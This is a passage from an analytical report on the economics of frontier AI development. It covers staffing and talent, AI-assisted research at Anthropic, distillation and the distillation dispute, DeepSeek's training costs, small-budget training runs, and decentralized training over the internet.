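All three spent more on R&D compute than on people. Staff mostly made up a smaller share of total costs than the 29 to 49 per cent that Cottier and colleagues found for four earlier models, though the totals here also include the cost of serving customers. Staff costs at both Chinese companies averaged roughly $165,000 per person per year, including pay in shares, which is modest compared with the cost of a training run.

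The leading American companies pay far more, mostly in shares. At the price Anthropic set for its stock-market listing in November 2026, its employees' shares and options were worth close to $250 billion. *Anthropic's IPO is set to make the average employee* (Fore, 2026) puts the average employee's wealth at over $40 million, though early employees raise that average a lot. Cameron cites an estimate that up to 2,800 people held more than $10 million each and 600 held more than $100 million. Most of this wealth comes from the rise in the share price, so it is a poor measure of annual pay. It can still make these people more expensive to hire, because a rival may have to replace the shares they would give up by leaving. Employees who already own their shares outright can afford to leave and start something of their own.

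Staff move between laboratories and take what they have learned with them. *#2 AI Labs*, an analysis of careers at the main laboratories, found that among employees hired at least two years earlier, 80 per cent at Anthropic had stayed for two years, compared with 78 per cent at DeepMind, 67 per cent at OpenAI and 64 per cent at Meta. Engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than the reverse. Palazzolo notes that many of OpenAI's technical staff came from Google, DeepMind, Nvidia and Meta.

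### Whether talent is a barrier of its own

If researchers go wherever there is computing power, a developer that can pay for it will also find staff, and staffing is not a separate barrier. The early history of the leading companies partly supports this. According to Pasricha's *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies*, during 2023 OpenAI grew from 375 people in February to 770, and Anthropic from 85 to 300. OpenAI released GPT-4 that March, so a company of fewer than 400 people, many of them not researchers, had built the strongest model of its day.

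Another developer, Cohere, grew to 275 people in the same year. It was almost as large as Anthropic but had raised only $435 million, compared with more than $7 billion for Anthropic, and only Anthropic went on to compete at the frontier. Besides having more money, Anthropic had several founders who had led the work on GPT-3 at OpenAI, which probably helped them raise that money.

Meta's experience is the best evidence that a developer with plenty of chips can still be short of talent. It had one of the largest fleets of AI chips in the world and thousands of AI staff when it released Llama 4 in April 2025, but the models disappointed many developers, and Meta postponed the largest of them. In June it agreed to pay about $14.3 billion for 49 per cent of Scale AI, a data company whose chief executive came to run Meta's new AI laboratory. It also offered researchers at rival companies enormous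 pay packages. Meta evidently thought that it lacked the right people, but poor management or bad research choices could explain Llama 4's problems equally well, and neither is quite the same as a shortage of talent.

Reflection AI shows that even a well-funded developer can be slow to hire experienced researchers. Two former DeepMind researchers founded it, but FutureSearch could identify only a few senior researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic or DeepMind among its roughly 320 employees. FutureSearch thinks noncompete agreements lasting six to 12 months generally slow hiring at companies like it, even those with plenty of capital. Some of these companies also prefer to stay small, so a low headcount may be a choice.

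Talent seems to be a separate barrier in the short run and much less of one over several years. A few hundred people can build a frontier model if enough of them have done it before. But people can learn to run a cluster of tens of thousands of chips only by working on one, and few employers have one. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, or about $1.9 million per employee. A researcher who wants to try ideas at that scale has few other places to go. Developers with that much compute therefore attract experienced people and also train new ones.

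DeepSeek is a partial exception, since it built strong models with a small team and less computing power than the American leaders. This shows that skill can partly make up for a shortage of chips, so talent is not only a by-product of compute.

### Whether AI can replace the missing staff

AI already does a large share of the work inside at least one frontier developer. Anthropic's October 2026 filing reports that Claude wrote over 90 per cent of the company's code contributions in September, and that engineers each contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reports that, by the company's own estimate, Claude led 26 per cent of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. The estimate was based on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and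 people still supervised the work. Rijo notes that the amended filing says the company may "imminently" meet its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI.

Progress has sped up far less than code writing. METR assessed the pace at Anthropic over 11 weeks, reviewing internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, and tentatively attributed some 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI. The pace estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the tests, and falls to 1.4 times when models from other laboratories are included. The Decoder reports that code review by people has become a bottleneck at Anthropic. Most ideas also still need an experiment on real chips before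 anyone knows whether they work.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that METR gives AI too much of the credit. When AI makes researchers more productive, a company has a strong incentive to buy more computing power to test their extra ideas, and that computing power then accounts for part of the faster progress. Counting it brings AI's share below half. The calculation uses a simple model in which

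software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45

where labour can be human or artificial. With compute fixed, doubling the pace takes about 3.5 times as much labour. Other estimates are higher. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that people would have to work about five times faster to double the pace, while Anthropic thought it would take roughly ten times the productivity gain it had observed.

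Outsiders can benefit from this automation too. Anyone can pay for a released model that writes training code, diagnoses a failing cluster or explains a published method, and a small team needs this help more than a company with thousands of engineers does. In one scenario in an essay Anthropic published in June, companies of 100 people do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. If that happens, a start-up will not need to hire hundreds of specialists before it can begin.

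The same formula suggests why the owners of compute may gain more. A newcomer with a tenth of a leader's R&D compute and an equally good research staff would improve its software at about 35 per cent of the leader's pace. It would need some 6.6 times the leader's research labour to keep up. If AI did nearly all the research at both companies, the newcomer's pace would fall to a tenth of the leader's, because AI labour runs on chips and the newcomer could run only a tenth as much of it. Its human researchers would no longer partly make up for its lack of compute.

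This is an extreme case, but the cost of AI labour is already growing quickly. Epoch AI finds that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at customer prices, has recently been doubling about every month. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* names "enough compute" as a condition for an AI system to be able to design its own successor.

Leading developers can also use their models before anyone else. In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 of its research staff how much an early version of Mythos had raised their output, and the median answer was about fourfold. The company had not yet announced the model, and outsiders were using weaker ones. Anthropic's staff could also give their model unpublished results that outsiders didn't have. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as a plan to have AI improve AI and a warning that the company will lose to its rivals if it fails.

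The formula covers only progress from a developer's own research. A newcomer can also copy what the leaders have already found, which takes far less labour and compute.

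## How developers with less computing power catch up

A developer with fewer chips than the leaders can try to get more out of each one. In its April 2026 analysis of who can compete at the frontier, Epoch AI considers whether such developers can do this by inventing better methods, copying methods that others have found, or training on the outputs of stronger models. The gap is about tenfold. In 2025, Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. If a new method makes everyone's training twice as efficient, a tenfold gap stays tenfold, so an approach narrows the gap only if it helps the poorer developer more than the richer one.

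### Inventing better methods

Developing a new method takes researchers' time and many experiments, but it is worthwhile if a model then reaches the same performance with fewer operations. DeepSeek is the usual example. Its V3 model, released in December 2024, is a mixture of experts, which means much of the network consists of small sub-networks and the model uses only a few of them for each token. V3 uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. DeepSeek also saved chip time by doing much of the training with eight-bit numbers.

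Another of DeepSeek's inventions, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), makes reinforcement learning cheaper. The older standard method needs a second model to estimate how well the main model should be doing. With GRPO, the main model writes a group of answers to the same question, and the algorithm compares each answer's score *r* with the rest of the group:

advantage = (*r* − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

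If four of 16 answers are correct and score 1 while the others score 0, each correct answer has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes the correct answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely.

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) reports that DeepSeek's V3 took 2.788 million chip-hours to train, against 30.84 million for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which used better chips and performed about as well or worse. But Meta's model was five months older and used all 405 billion of its parameters for every token, while V3's mixture-of-experts design uses only a fraction of its parameters. Meta adopted that design in its next generation, Llama 4, so DeepSeek's advantage from it was temporary.

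Epoch AI expects richer developers to invent faster than poorer ones, if anything, because they can run more experiments and pay more for talent. Junior researchers earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Some inventions also save more on larger runs, including the Transformer, the network design behind nearly all language models. Google invented the Transformer, and OpenAI built the first reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before it answers. Poorer developers might still have one advantage, because a failed gamble on a small training run wastes less money, so they can afford to try riskier ideas.

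Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tested how much developers' own methods matter, using 809 models released up to March 2025. They fitted this equation to scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test:

ln(score ÷ (1 − score)) = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(training compute) + period + developer + model

The last three terms capture methods that everyone shares, methods particular to one developer, and features specific to a single model. By this equation, a model that scores 70 per cent would have scored about 51 per cent with a tenth of the compute. Compute accounts for 80 to 90 per cent of performance at the frontier. Among smaller models, some developers are up to 61 times as efficient as others, but DeepSeek is only 2.3 times as efficient as the small developers that serve as the baseline. These figures come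 from one test, and the data end before most reasoning models appeared. The developer term can also include the benefit of training on a stronger model's outputs, so it may not reflect only the developer's own inventions.

### Copying what others have found

Copying a method saves many of the experiments that went into finding it. It still requires people who can reconstruct the method from papers, rumours and what new colleagues remember, and enough computing power to get it working. Knowing that something is possible also helps. Within seven months of DeepMind presenting AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, a small academic team had built a rival called RoseTTAFold. It scored 80.3 per cent on a standard measure, compared with 90.2 for AlphaFold 2, and took about half the compute by Epoch AI's estimate.

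Reasoning models spread faster. OpenAI announced its first, o1, in September 2024, and DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP in total to train and guesses that o1 took ten times as much.

Developers with less computing power have difficulty catching up by copying because the leading companies can copy too. DeepSeek publishes its methods, and the leading companies read them. Epoch AI has heard, only by word of mouth, that Anthropic reproduced reasoning models about two weeks after the o1 announcement. A developer that copies a method also has to start a new training run, which might take three months, and the leader keeps improving in the meantime. MiniMax and Z.ai still use most of their R&D compute for things other than final training runs, so copying has evidently not removed their need for experiments.

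### How distillation works

Distillation is the approach most likely to favour developers with less computing power, because the leaders have no stronger model to learn from. The developer has the stronger model, the teacher, answer a large set of questions or tasks, preferably with its reasoning written out, and throws away answers that are wrong or badly written. It then fine-tunes its own model, the student, to predict the teacher's text token by token, as in pre-training but on far less material. The student only has to imitate ways of solving problems that the teacher may have needed an enormous amount of trial and error to find.

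In distillation as originally defined, a student model learns from the probabilities that a teacher model assigns to every possible next token, which carry more information than the text alone. A customer using a company's API usually gets only the text.

DeepSeek tested the method on its own model, R1. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes ordinary fine-tuning of several smaller open-weight models on 800,000 samples generated with R1, with no reinforcement learning. Epoch AI states instead that the smaller models had access to R1's full probabilities. If DeepSeek's description is right, the experiment is a better guide to what an outsider without access to those probabilities could do.

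The table shows results for student models built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models. AIME is a difficult mathematics competition for school students, MATH is an easier set of competition problems, and GPQA Diamond contains graduate-level science questions, each with four possible answers.

| Model | Parameters used per token | AIME 2024 | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
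| Student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |
| Qwen2.5-32B with its own reinforcement learning | 32 billion | 47.0% | 91.6% | 55.0% |

The smallest student model beats GPT-4o on MATH and AIME, where GPT-4o scored 74.6 per cent and 9.3 per cent. On GPQA, however, the student scores only nine percentage points above guessing. A small model can learn a style of mathematical reasoning much more easily than it can store scientific knowledge.

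Distillation was also cheap. The samples averaged about 5,000 tokens each, or 4 billion in total, which is about 0.03 per cent of the text V3 saw in pre-training. DeepSeek spent 5,000 chip-hours, about $10,000, on creating its fine-tuning data. Training the 32-billion-parameter student on two or three passes through that data would cost about $2,500 to $3,700, by the formula used earlier for training runs. These figures exclude the cost of training R1 and Qwen.

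### What distillation can't do

Epoch AI thinks distillation can cut the compute needed to match a model across a broad range of abilities by several times, but probably not by ten times. It calls the evidence patchy. Some of it comes from OpenAI's "mini" models, which may have several times fewer parameters than the models they learned from. People preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56 per cent of the time, but the mini models often do worse on tasks that depend on remembering facts. A developer that distils with particular tests in mind can save much more compute on those tests, but the resulting model can disappoint on other tasks.

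A developer also needs its own reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) if it wants a model that can work in many different settings. The distilled 32-billion-parameter model in the table beat the one trained with reinforcement learning, but its teacher had to be trained that way first. DeepSeek found that two small models, of 7 and 16 billion parameters, hardly improved on AIME under reinforcement learning, and it saw substantial gains only from 32 billion upwards. With V3 as the starting point, the reinforcement learning and data for R1 cost only $294,000 in chip time. To get the same result for that price, another developer would need a strong base model, either its own or one it downloaded.

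Finally, the leaders can keep their best models from most customers, as Anthropic did at first with Mythos, so that fewer developers can use them to train student models.

### Anthropic's accusation

Leading companies routinely distil their own models into cheaper ones, but distilling another company's model without permission is contentious. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI (the developer of the Kimi models) and MiniMax of distilling Claude without permission. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the three companies had more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, and it says the companies used resellers that spread requests over large networks of accounts.

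Anthropic attributes over 13 million exchanges with Claude to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. MiniMax mainly targeted coding and tool use, and when Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Among other things, DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers and to grade answers, which would provide scores for reinforcement learning. Anthropic says it identified the companies from IP addresses, account data and, in some cases, information from other firms.

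If the typical exchange had 10,000 tokens, as the analyst Nathan Lambert suggests, MiniMax would have obtained about 130 billion tokens, over 30 times as many as the models distilled from R1 needed. That could improve a model considerably. DeepSeek would have obtained about 1.5 billion, which seems too little to explain much of its progress.

Anthropic published neither the underlying data nor any response from the three companies, so outsiders can't check the attribution. Anthropic also has an interest in the conclusion, since it supports export controls on chips and argues that much of Chinese developers' rapid progress comes from using American models. Fortune (2026) asked where standard industry practice begins. Researchers have also looked for telltale words and phrases that one model might have picked up from another. Some of the results suggest that DeepSeek used outputs from OpenAI's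 models and later from Google's, but Epoch AI is unsure how much weight to give these results and has heard similar suggestions about Anthropic and DeepSeek's data.

### What DeepSeek's $5.6 million paid for

Many people concluded from V3 that a near-frontier model costs less than $6 million. The figure comes from DeepSeek's own *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), which breaks it down as follows, at an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour:

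| Stage | H800 chip-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Training on longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.01 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

The chip-hours reported for DeepSeek-V3 are believable. The model uses 37 billion parameters per token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which takes about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. To finish in the reported pre-training time, the chips had to run at 35 per cent of their sixteen-bit peak speed. That is an ordinary figure, and eight-bit arithmetic makes it easier to reach. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) uses standard scaling formulas and gets a similar answer, about 2.5 million chip-hours.

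The misunderstanding is about what DeepSeek's total for V3 covers. DeepSeek stated plainly that it excludes earlier research and experiments. It also excludes salaries, and the $2 per chip-hour is a notional rent for a cluster of 2,048 chips that DeepSeek already had to have. The tiny sum for post-training is also misleading, because V3 learned some of its reasoning by distillation from a model in the R1 series, and the table leaves out the cost of training that model. Because of concerns about such single figures, *Olmo 3* (2025) reports elapsed training time instead.

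If final runs made up the same share of R&D compute at DeepSeek as at OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai, V3's share of DeepSeek's R&D compute bill would have been roughly $25 million to $58 million. That is still cheap. The training run alone for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which V3 roughly matched on standard tests, cost tens of millions of dollars. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out six months earlier, and methods improved before V3's release.

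### DeepSeek's newer models

DeepSeek released previews of V4-Pro and V4-Flash in April 2026, followed by V4.1-Flash in September. According to The Decoder, V4-Pro was the largest open-weight model at the time of its release. The pre-training estimates below apply the earlier formula to the sizes that DeepSeek gives in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) and *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), assuming 35 per cent utilisation and $2 per chip-hour.

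| Model | Total parameters | Used per token | Training tokens | Estimated FLOP | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V4-Flash | 284 billion | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | $4 million |
| V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | $16 million |
| V4.1-Flash | 552 billion | 16 billion | 45 trillion | 4.3 × 10²⁴ | $7 million |

Before post-training, V4.1-Flash performed about as well as V4-Pro in DeepSeek's internal tests, with less than half the estimated compute. DeepSeek credits both better training data and the new design.

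DeepSeek's post-training of V4 shows that a developer can distil from its own models instead of a rival's. DeepSeek used reinforcement learning to train separate specialist models in mathematics, coding and other fields. It then had a single student model generate answers, and trained it to bring its token probabilities on those answers closer to the specialists'. For V4.1-Flash, DeepSeek reports no new post-training algorithm. It built automated systems that produce tasks and practice environments, and trained on more of them. This fits Epoch AI's view that poorer developers still have to do large-scale reinforcement learning themselves.

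### Whether efficiency closes a tenfold gap

Epoch AI concludes that efficiency probably can't make up for having a tenth of the compute, though it doesn't rule it out. The best evidence that it can comes from the Chinese releases of mid-2026. DeepSeek reports that V4.1-Flash matches leading closed models on several standard tests of agents, including Terminal-Bench 2.1, and can complete over 95 per cent of real-world tasks. Anyone can download the model, and Franzen (2026), in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate*, lists its off-peak price as $0.60 per million output tokens, compared with $20 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and $25 for Claude Opus 5. Moonshot's Kimi K3 is about as good at reasoning as V4.1-Flash, and AsiaOne's *DeepSeek releases official V4 Pro model as it steps up expansion* (2026) describes DeepSeek as trying to regain ground from its Chinese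 competitors.

DeepSeek's own results also show where compute still matters. V4.1-Flash falls behind on Terminal-Bench 4.0, whose scientific tasks need expert knowledge, and trails the largest closed systems on tasks involving images. According to Franzen, early outside tests pointed to good value for money but no clear lead in ability. DeepSeek estimated that the V4 preview trailed the frontier in reasoning by three to six months. GPT-6 Astra, released in the same month as V4.1-Flash, took nearly 100 times as much training compute as V4-Pro is estimated to have used.

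A developer can have much less compute than the leaders and be only months behind, because training runs grow and methods improve quickly. The largest known training run grew about ninefold in the 19 months to September 2026. Mertens and colleagues find that shared improvements in methods had the same effect as increasing compute 7.5-fold over a period of similar length. Together, these would increase effective compute about 70-fold in 19 months, or tenfold in roughly ten months. A developer with a tenth of the leaders' compute and equally good methods should therefore be about ten months behind. Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, and with a tenth of the compute, their developers would need only about a twofold advantage in efficiency to stay that close. This calculation is crude because it combines growth rates from different years, and if the gap in training compute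 is much wider than tenfold, the efficiency advantage must be larger.

*The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) claims more than DeepSeek's results show. It cites GPT-5 to argue that "large pre-training runs are not required for frontier capability". But a smaller final training run, like GPT-5's, does little to help developers with less computing power if the experiments leading up to it keep needing more.

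DeepSeek itself is now buying more compute. Its chief executive once said that "money has never been the problem for us" and that the problem was the American ban on exporting advanced chips. Yet in June 2026 the company took outside investment for the first time, raising more than 50 billion yuan (about $7.4 billion) at a valuation above $50 billion (Li, 2026, *Inside DeepSeek's US$7.4 billion funding raise*). By early October it was close to raising over 80 billion yuan more, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *DeepSeek raises more than €10bn in new funding round* (Kitson, 2026). *DeepSeek plans to raise $15b in new funding round* (Global Times, 2026) later cited a Chinese press report that the target was 100 billion yuan and that computing power was the main priority. DeepSeek did not comment.

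The company is reportedly building a large data centre in Inner Mongolia and hiring engineers to design its own chip. If it raises the full $15 billion, the money would cover about four and a half months of computing and infrastructure at Anthropic's third-quarter spending rate.

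## Training a model from scratch on a small budget

A developer that isn't trying to match the leaders can spend far less than DeepSeek does. The table covers four well-documented models trained from raw text and, for comparison, the largest known frontier run. The FLOP figures for Olmo 3 and Trinity Large come from applying the earlier formula to their published sizes, and the one for nanochat is based on an assumed utilisation of 35 per cent.

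| Model | Cost | Chips and time | People | Training data | FLOP | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nanochat (October 2025) | About $100 | 8 H100s, 4 hours | 1 | Ready-made web text and conversations | 4 × 10¹⁹ | Simple conversation, somewhat below GPT-2 (2019) |
| Apertus 70B (September 2025) | No price published; $12 million at $2 per chip-hour | Up to 4,096 GH200s, 6 million chip-hours | About 100, including a core team of 17 | 15 trillion tokens in 1,811 languages | 6.7 × 10²⁴ | Strong across languages, weak at mathematics |
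| Olmo 3 32B (late 2025) | $2.75 million | 1,024 H100s, 56 days | Under 70, about 30 of them core | 5.7 trillion tokens | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | Close to the best open-weight models of its size |
| Trinity Large (early 2026) | About $20 million, including three other models | 2,048 B300s, 33 days | 66 at three companies | 17 trillion tokens | 1.3 × 10²⁴ | First version roughly level with Llama 4 Maverick |
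| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | Perhaps $1.5 billion at rental prices | More than 100,000 GPUs | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | 9.4 × 10²⁶ | Frontier |

GPT-6 Astra took about 140 times as much training compute as Apertus, 700 to 850 times as much as Trinity Large and Olmo 3, and over 20 million times as much as nanochat.

### What the money buys

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, wrote nanochat as a small, readable program that covers every stage from raw text to a chat page. In *nanochat*, Willison (2025) says the program has around 8,000 lines of code and describes a sample conversation as almost coherent. Training for 12 hours instead of four gives a model slightly better than GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019.

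Later versions are faster. According to the project's documentation, copied on cnb.cool, beating GPT-2 on a combined benchmark score now takes about three hours and $72, while training GPT-2 itself cost roughly $43,000. The cost of reaching that level has therefore fallen about 600-fold in seven years, or 2.5-fold a year. The resulting model is still of 2019 quality, so it is good for learning how training works and trying out ideas, but useless for almost anything that needs a correct answer.

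More compute doesn't reliably produce a better model. Apertus, which two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre built, used six times as much compute as Olmo 3. In tests by the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), which makes Olmo, Apertus scored 0.3 per cent on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, while Olmo 3.1 Think, the strongest version of Olmo 3, scored 80.6. Most of that gap probably comes from post-training. Ai2's previous model, Olmo 2, had no comparable training in step-by-step reasoning and scored only 4.6. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Apertus*, list reinforcement learning on checkable tasks as future work. They focused on other goals, such as covering languages that most developers ignore and excluding websites whose owners had opted out of AI training.

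The American start-up Arcee AI gives no cost for Trinity Large in its technical report, and other sources disagree about what the reported $20 million covered. VentureBeat's *Arcee's U.S.-made open source Trinity Large and 10T checkpoint offer rare look* attributes it to the 33-day training run alone. Lockwood, in notes on Arcee's announcement, writes that it covered four models over six months, including salaries, data and storage. Lockwood's account is more plausible, because the run took 1.6 million chip-hours. Spending $20 million on that run alone would mean over $12 per chip-hour, which is very high even for new chips.

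Arcee spent most of its cluster time on pre-training and had little left for post-training. According to Arcee AI's *Trinity-Large-Preview*, the first version beat Meta's Llama 4 Maverick on two of four tests and lost on the other two, including GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate science questions, where it scored 63 per cent to Maverick's 70. A later version with more post-training did much better at agent work. Arcee AI's *Trinity-Large-Thinking* reports a score of 94.7 per cent on τ²-Bench, which tests how well a model uses software tools to serve customers.

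### How Ai2 trained Olmo 3

Ai2 has released almost everything needed to reproduce Olmo 3, including the training text, code, logs and intermediate versions of the model. *Olmo 3* also reports how long the work took.

Pre-training on 5.5 trillion tokens took about 45 days, first on 512 chips and then on 1,024. At the normal speed of 1,960 tokens a second per chip, it would have taken 780,000 chip-hours, but it took nearly 980,000. Crashes, restarts and running below full speed therefore used up about a fifth of the chip time, worth some $400,000.

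The team then trained two copies of the model on 100 billion tokens each, chosen to improve mathematics, coding and question answering, and merged them. This stage, called midtraining, took a day and a half. Another day of training on long documents taught the model to handle about 65,000 tokens at once.

Post-training took nine days. The researchers began with supervised fine-tuning on worked examples of reasoning. To find out how large each adjustment to the weights should be, they tried four settings at once on 256 chips each and kept the best. Next they trained the model on pairs of better and worse answers. Reinforcement learning took another five days, including at least one lost to technical problems. After the first release, they continued reinforcement learning for 21 days on 224 chips to make Olmo 3.1 Think. This adds about $226,000 to the $2.75 million.

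The total also leaves out the research behind the recipe. Ai2 developed its methods on models of 7 billion parameters or fewer, and had to find a way to learn anything from the smallest ones. A tiny model guesses at random on mathematics and coding tests, so its score hardly changes when the training data gets better. The team instead measured how well the small model predicted the text of the correct answer:

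bits per byte = −log₂(probability of the correct answer) ÷ length of the answer in bytes

A lower number means the model gives the correct answer a higher probability, and the number can fall long before the model gets any answers right. The largest of these experiments trained a billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens. At the main run's utilisation, that costs about $800, which a university group could afford many times over.

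### What small teams borrow and what they do themselves

Cleaned text is the most valuable thing a small team can get for free. Ai2's first public dataset, *Dolma* (2024), had three trillion tokens, and its successor has nine trillion, with smaller samples for people who have less compute. Apertus used FineWeb-2, a public multilingual collection. According to *Build a ChatGPT Clone for $100*, Karpathy took nanochat's text and example conversations from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and data.

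Training code is also free. The Apertus team adapted Nvidia's Megatron-LM, and Arcee adapted TorchTitan. Arcee also followed a published DeepSeek design for its mixture of experts and copied some of DeepSeek's rules for splitting text into tokens. It trained on scientific PDFs that Ai2 had converted to text.

Some training data comes from other models. According to *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026), "stronger teacher models" generated some of Trinity's example instructions, a form of distillation. Arcee's data supplier, DatologyAI, generated over eight trillion tokens for pre-training, mostly by having models rewrite good web pages in other formats and styles. Few small teams could generate that much data themselves.

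Even with a public recipe, a team has to keep a large cluster running. The Apertus team had to deal with a faulty chip driver, storage that was too slow and a bug in the Linux operating system that crashed machines. It needed help from the manufacturers with several of these problems.

Arcee's first attempts at Trinity Large failed in a different way. In a mixture of experts, a small component called a router selects which sub-networks process each token. The router sent too many tokens to some sub-networks and too few to others, and the model stopped improving. Each fix worked for a while before the problem came back. Running short of time, the team made six changes at once. The run then stayed stable, but nobody knows which changes mattered.

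Arcee had help with this work. VentureBeat describes a team of 30, but more than half of the 66 people credited in the technical report worked for DatologyAI or for Prime Intellect, which managed the cluster and had already trained a model of its own. A small company with enough money can therefore buy some of the experience it lacks.

Raising that money was hard. Arcee spent about half of all the venture capital it had raised, The Decoder reports. Its chief executive said that almost every leading venture firm had turned the company down, according to 凤凰网科技's *美媒揭美国AI最尴尬一幕* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Wall Street Journal article. Investors changed their minds once the model existed, and by September they valued Arcee at more than $1 billion (Dina, *Arcee AI raises Series B at a $1bn+ valuation*, 2026). The Apertus team avoided this problem with a grant of time on a public supercomputer,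 but few countries have a machine that large.

### Training over the internet

People who can't afford a cluster might pool the chips they have, but the obstacle is communication between the chips. In ordinary training, each chip computes from its own share of the text how the weights should change. The chips then average their results, and all of them must wait for this exchange to finish before they update the weights and begin the next step from identical copies.

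For a model with 72 billion parameters, one set of weight changes takes up 144 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. Each chip in the Apertus cluster had a connection of 200 gigabits a second, but a home or office connection that uploads at 110 megabits a second would need almost three hours to send those changes once, after perhaps 40 seconds of computing. *Agora* (2026) points out that ordinary training also assumes identical chips and stable hardware under one owner, conditions that volunteers don't provide.

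Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, describe the largest run so far to get around this. Each participant trained a separate copy of the model for 30 steps, which took 20 minutes, before exchanging anything. The participant's software then calculated how far each weight had moved. From every block of 4,096 values it sent only the 64 largest, rounded to two bits each, and it carried most of the remainder over to the next round. Everyone downloaded the results and applied the same update:

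new weights = old weights − average of the participants' compressed changes

where each change is the old weights minus the participant's weights after 30 steps. Compression made each exchange over 146 times smaller, and exchanging once every 30 steps instead of every step brought the total saving to more than 4,000-fold. Communication took 70 seconds per round, so the chips were busy about 94.5 per cent of the time. There is a limit to this, because the copies drift apart between exchanges and the model suffers if they drift too far.

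Anyone with suitable hardware could join and earn rewards through a blockchain, which created an incentive to cheat. A checking program therefore tested whether each contribution improved the model, and whether the improvement was larger on the text assigned to that participant than on other text. A participant who copied someone else's work would tend to fail the second test.

Lidin and colleagues also tested two earlier models trained over the internet, from Prime Intellect and Nous Research. MMLU is a broad multiple-choice test on which guessing scores 25 per cent.

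| Model | Parameters | Tokens | FLOP | GPT-6 Astra's compute | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | 16,000 times as much | 32.7% |
| Consilience (2025) | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ | 3,300 times as much | 24.2% |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | 2,000 times as much | 67.1% |

Covenant-72B is a real advance on the other two, and it slightly beats Meta's Llama 2 70B, which scored 65.6 per cent. But Llama 2 came out in 2023, so the best internet-trained model was almost three years behind when it was released. Internet-trained models aren't catching up in compute either. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale*, written before Covenant, estimated that the largest of them used about 1,000 times less compute than frontier models such as Grok 4. Covenant used over 1,000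 times less than GPT-6 Astra.

Hobbyists didn't train it either, since each participant needed at least eight of Nvidia's B200 data-centre chips to hold a full copy of the model. About 17 participants contributed at a time, which makes roughly 135 chips if each brought the minimum. Another approach splits a single model across participants, so each holds only part of it. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) describes a public run of this kind in 2025, but the model had only 7.5 billion parameters.

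It is also unclear whether training over the internet saves money. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) notes that such projects don't usually report their total costs. The leading companies can use the same techniques, and a company with ten large sites gains far more from linking them than volunteers gain from linking a few servers. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) presents a method that needs much less bandwidth and can use spare chips in other regions. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) reports that developers have already trained several frontier models across more than one data centre.

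### How much the shortfall matters

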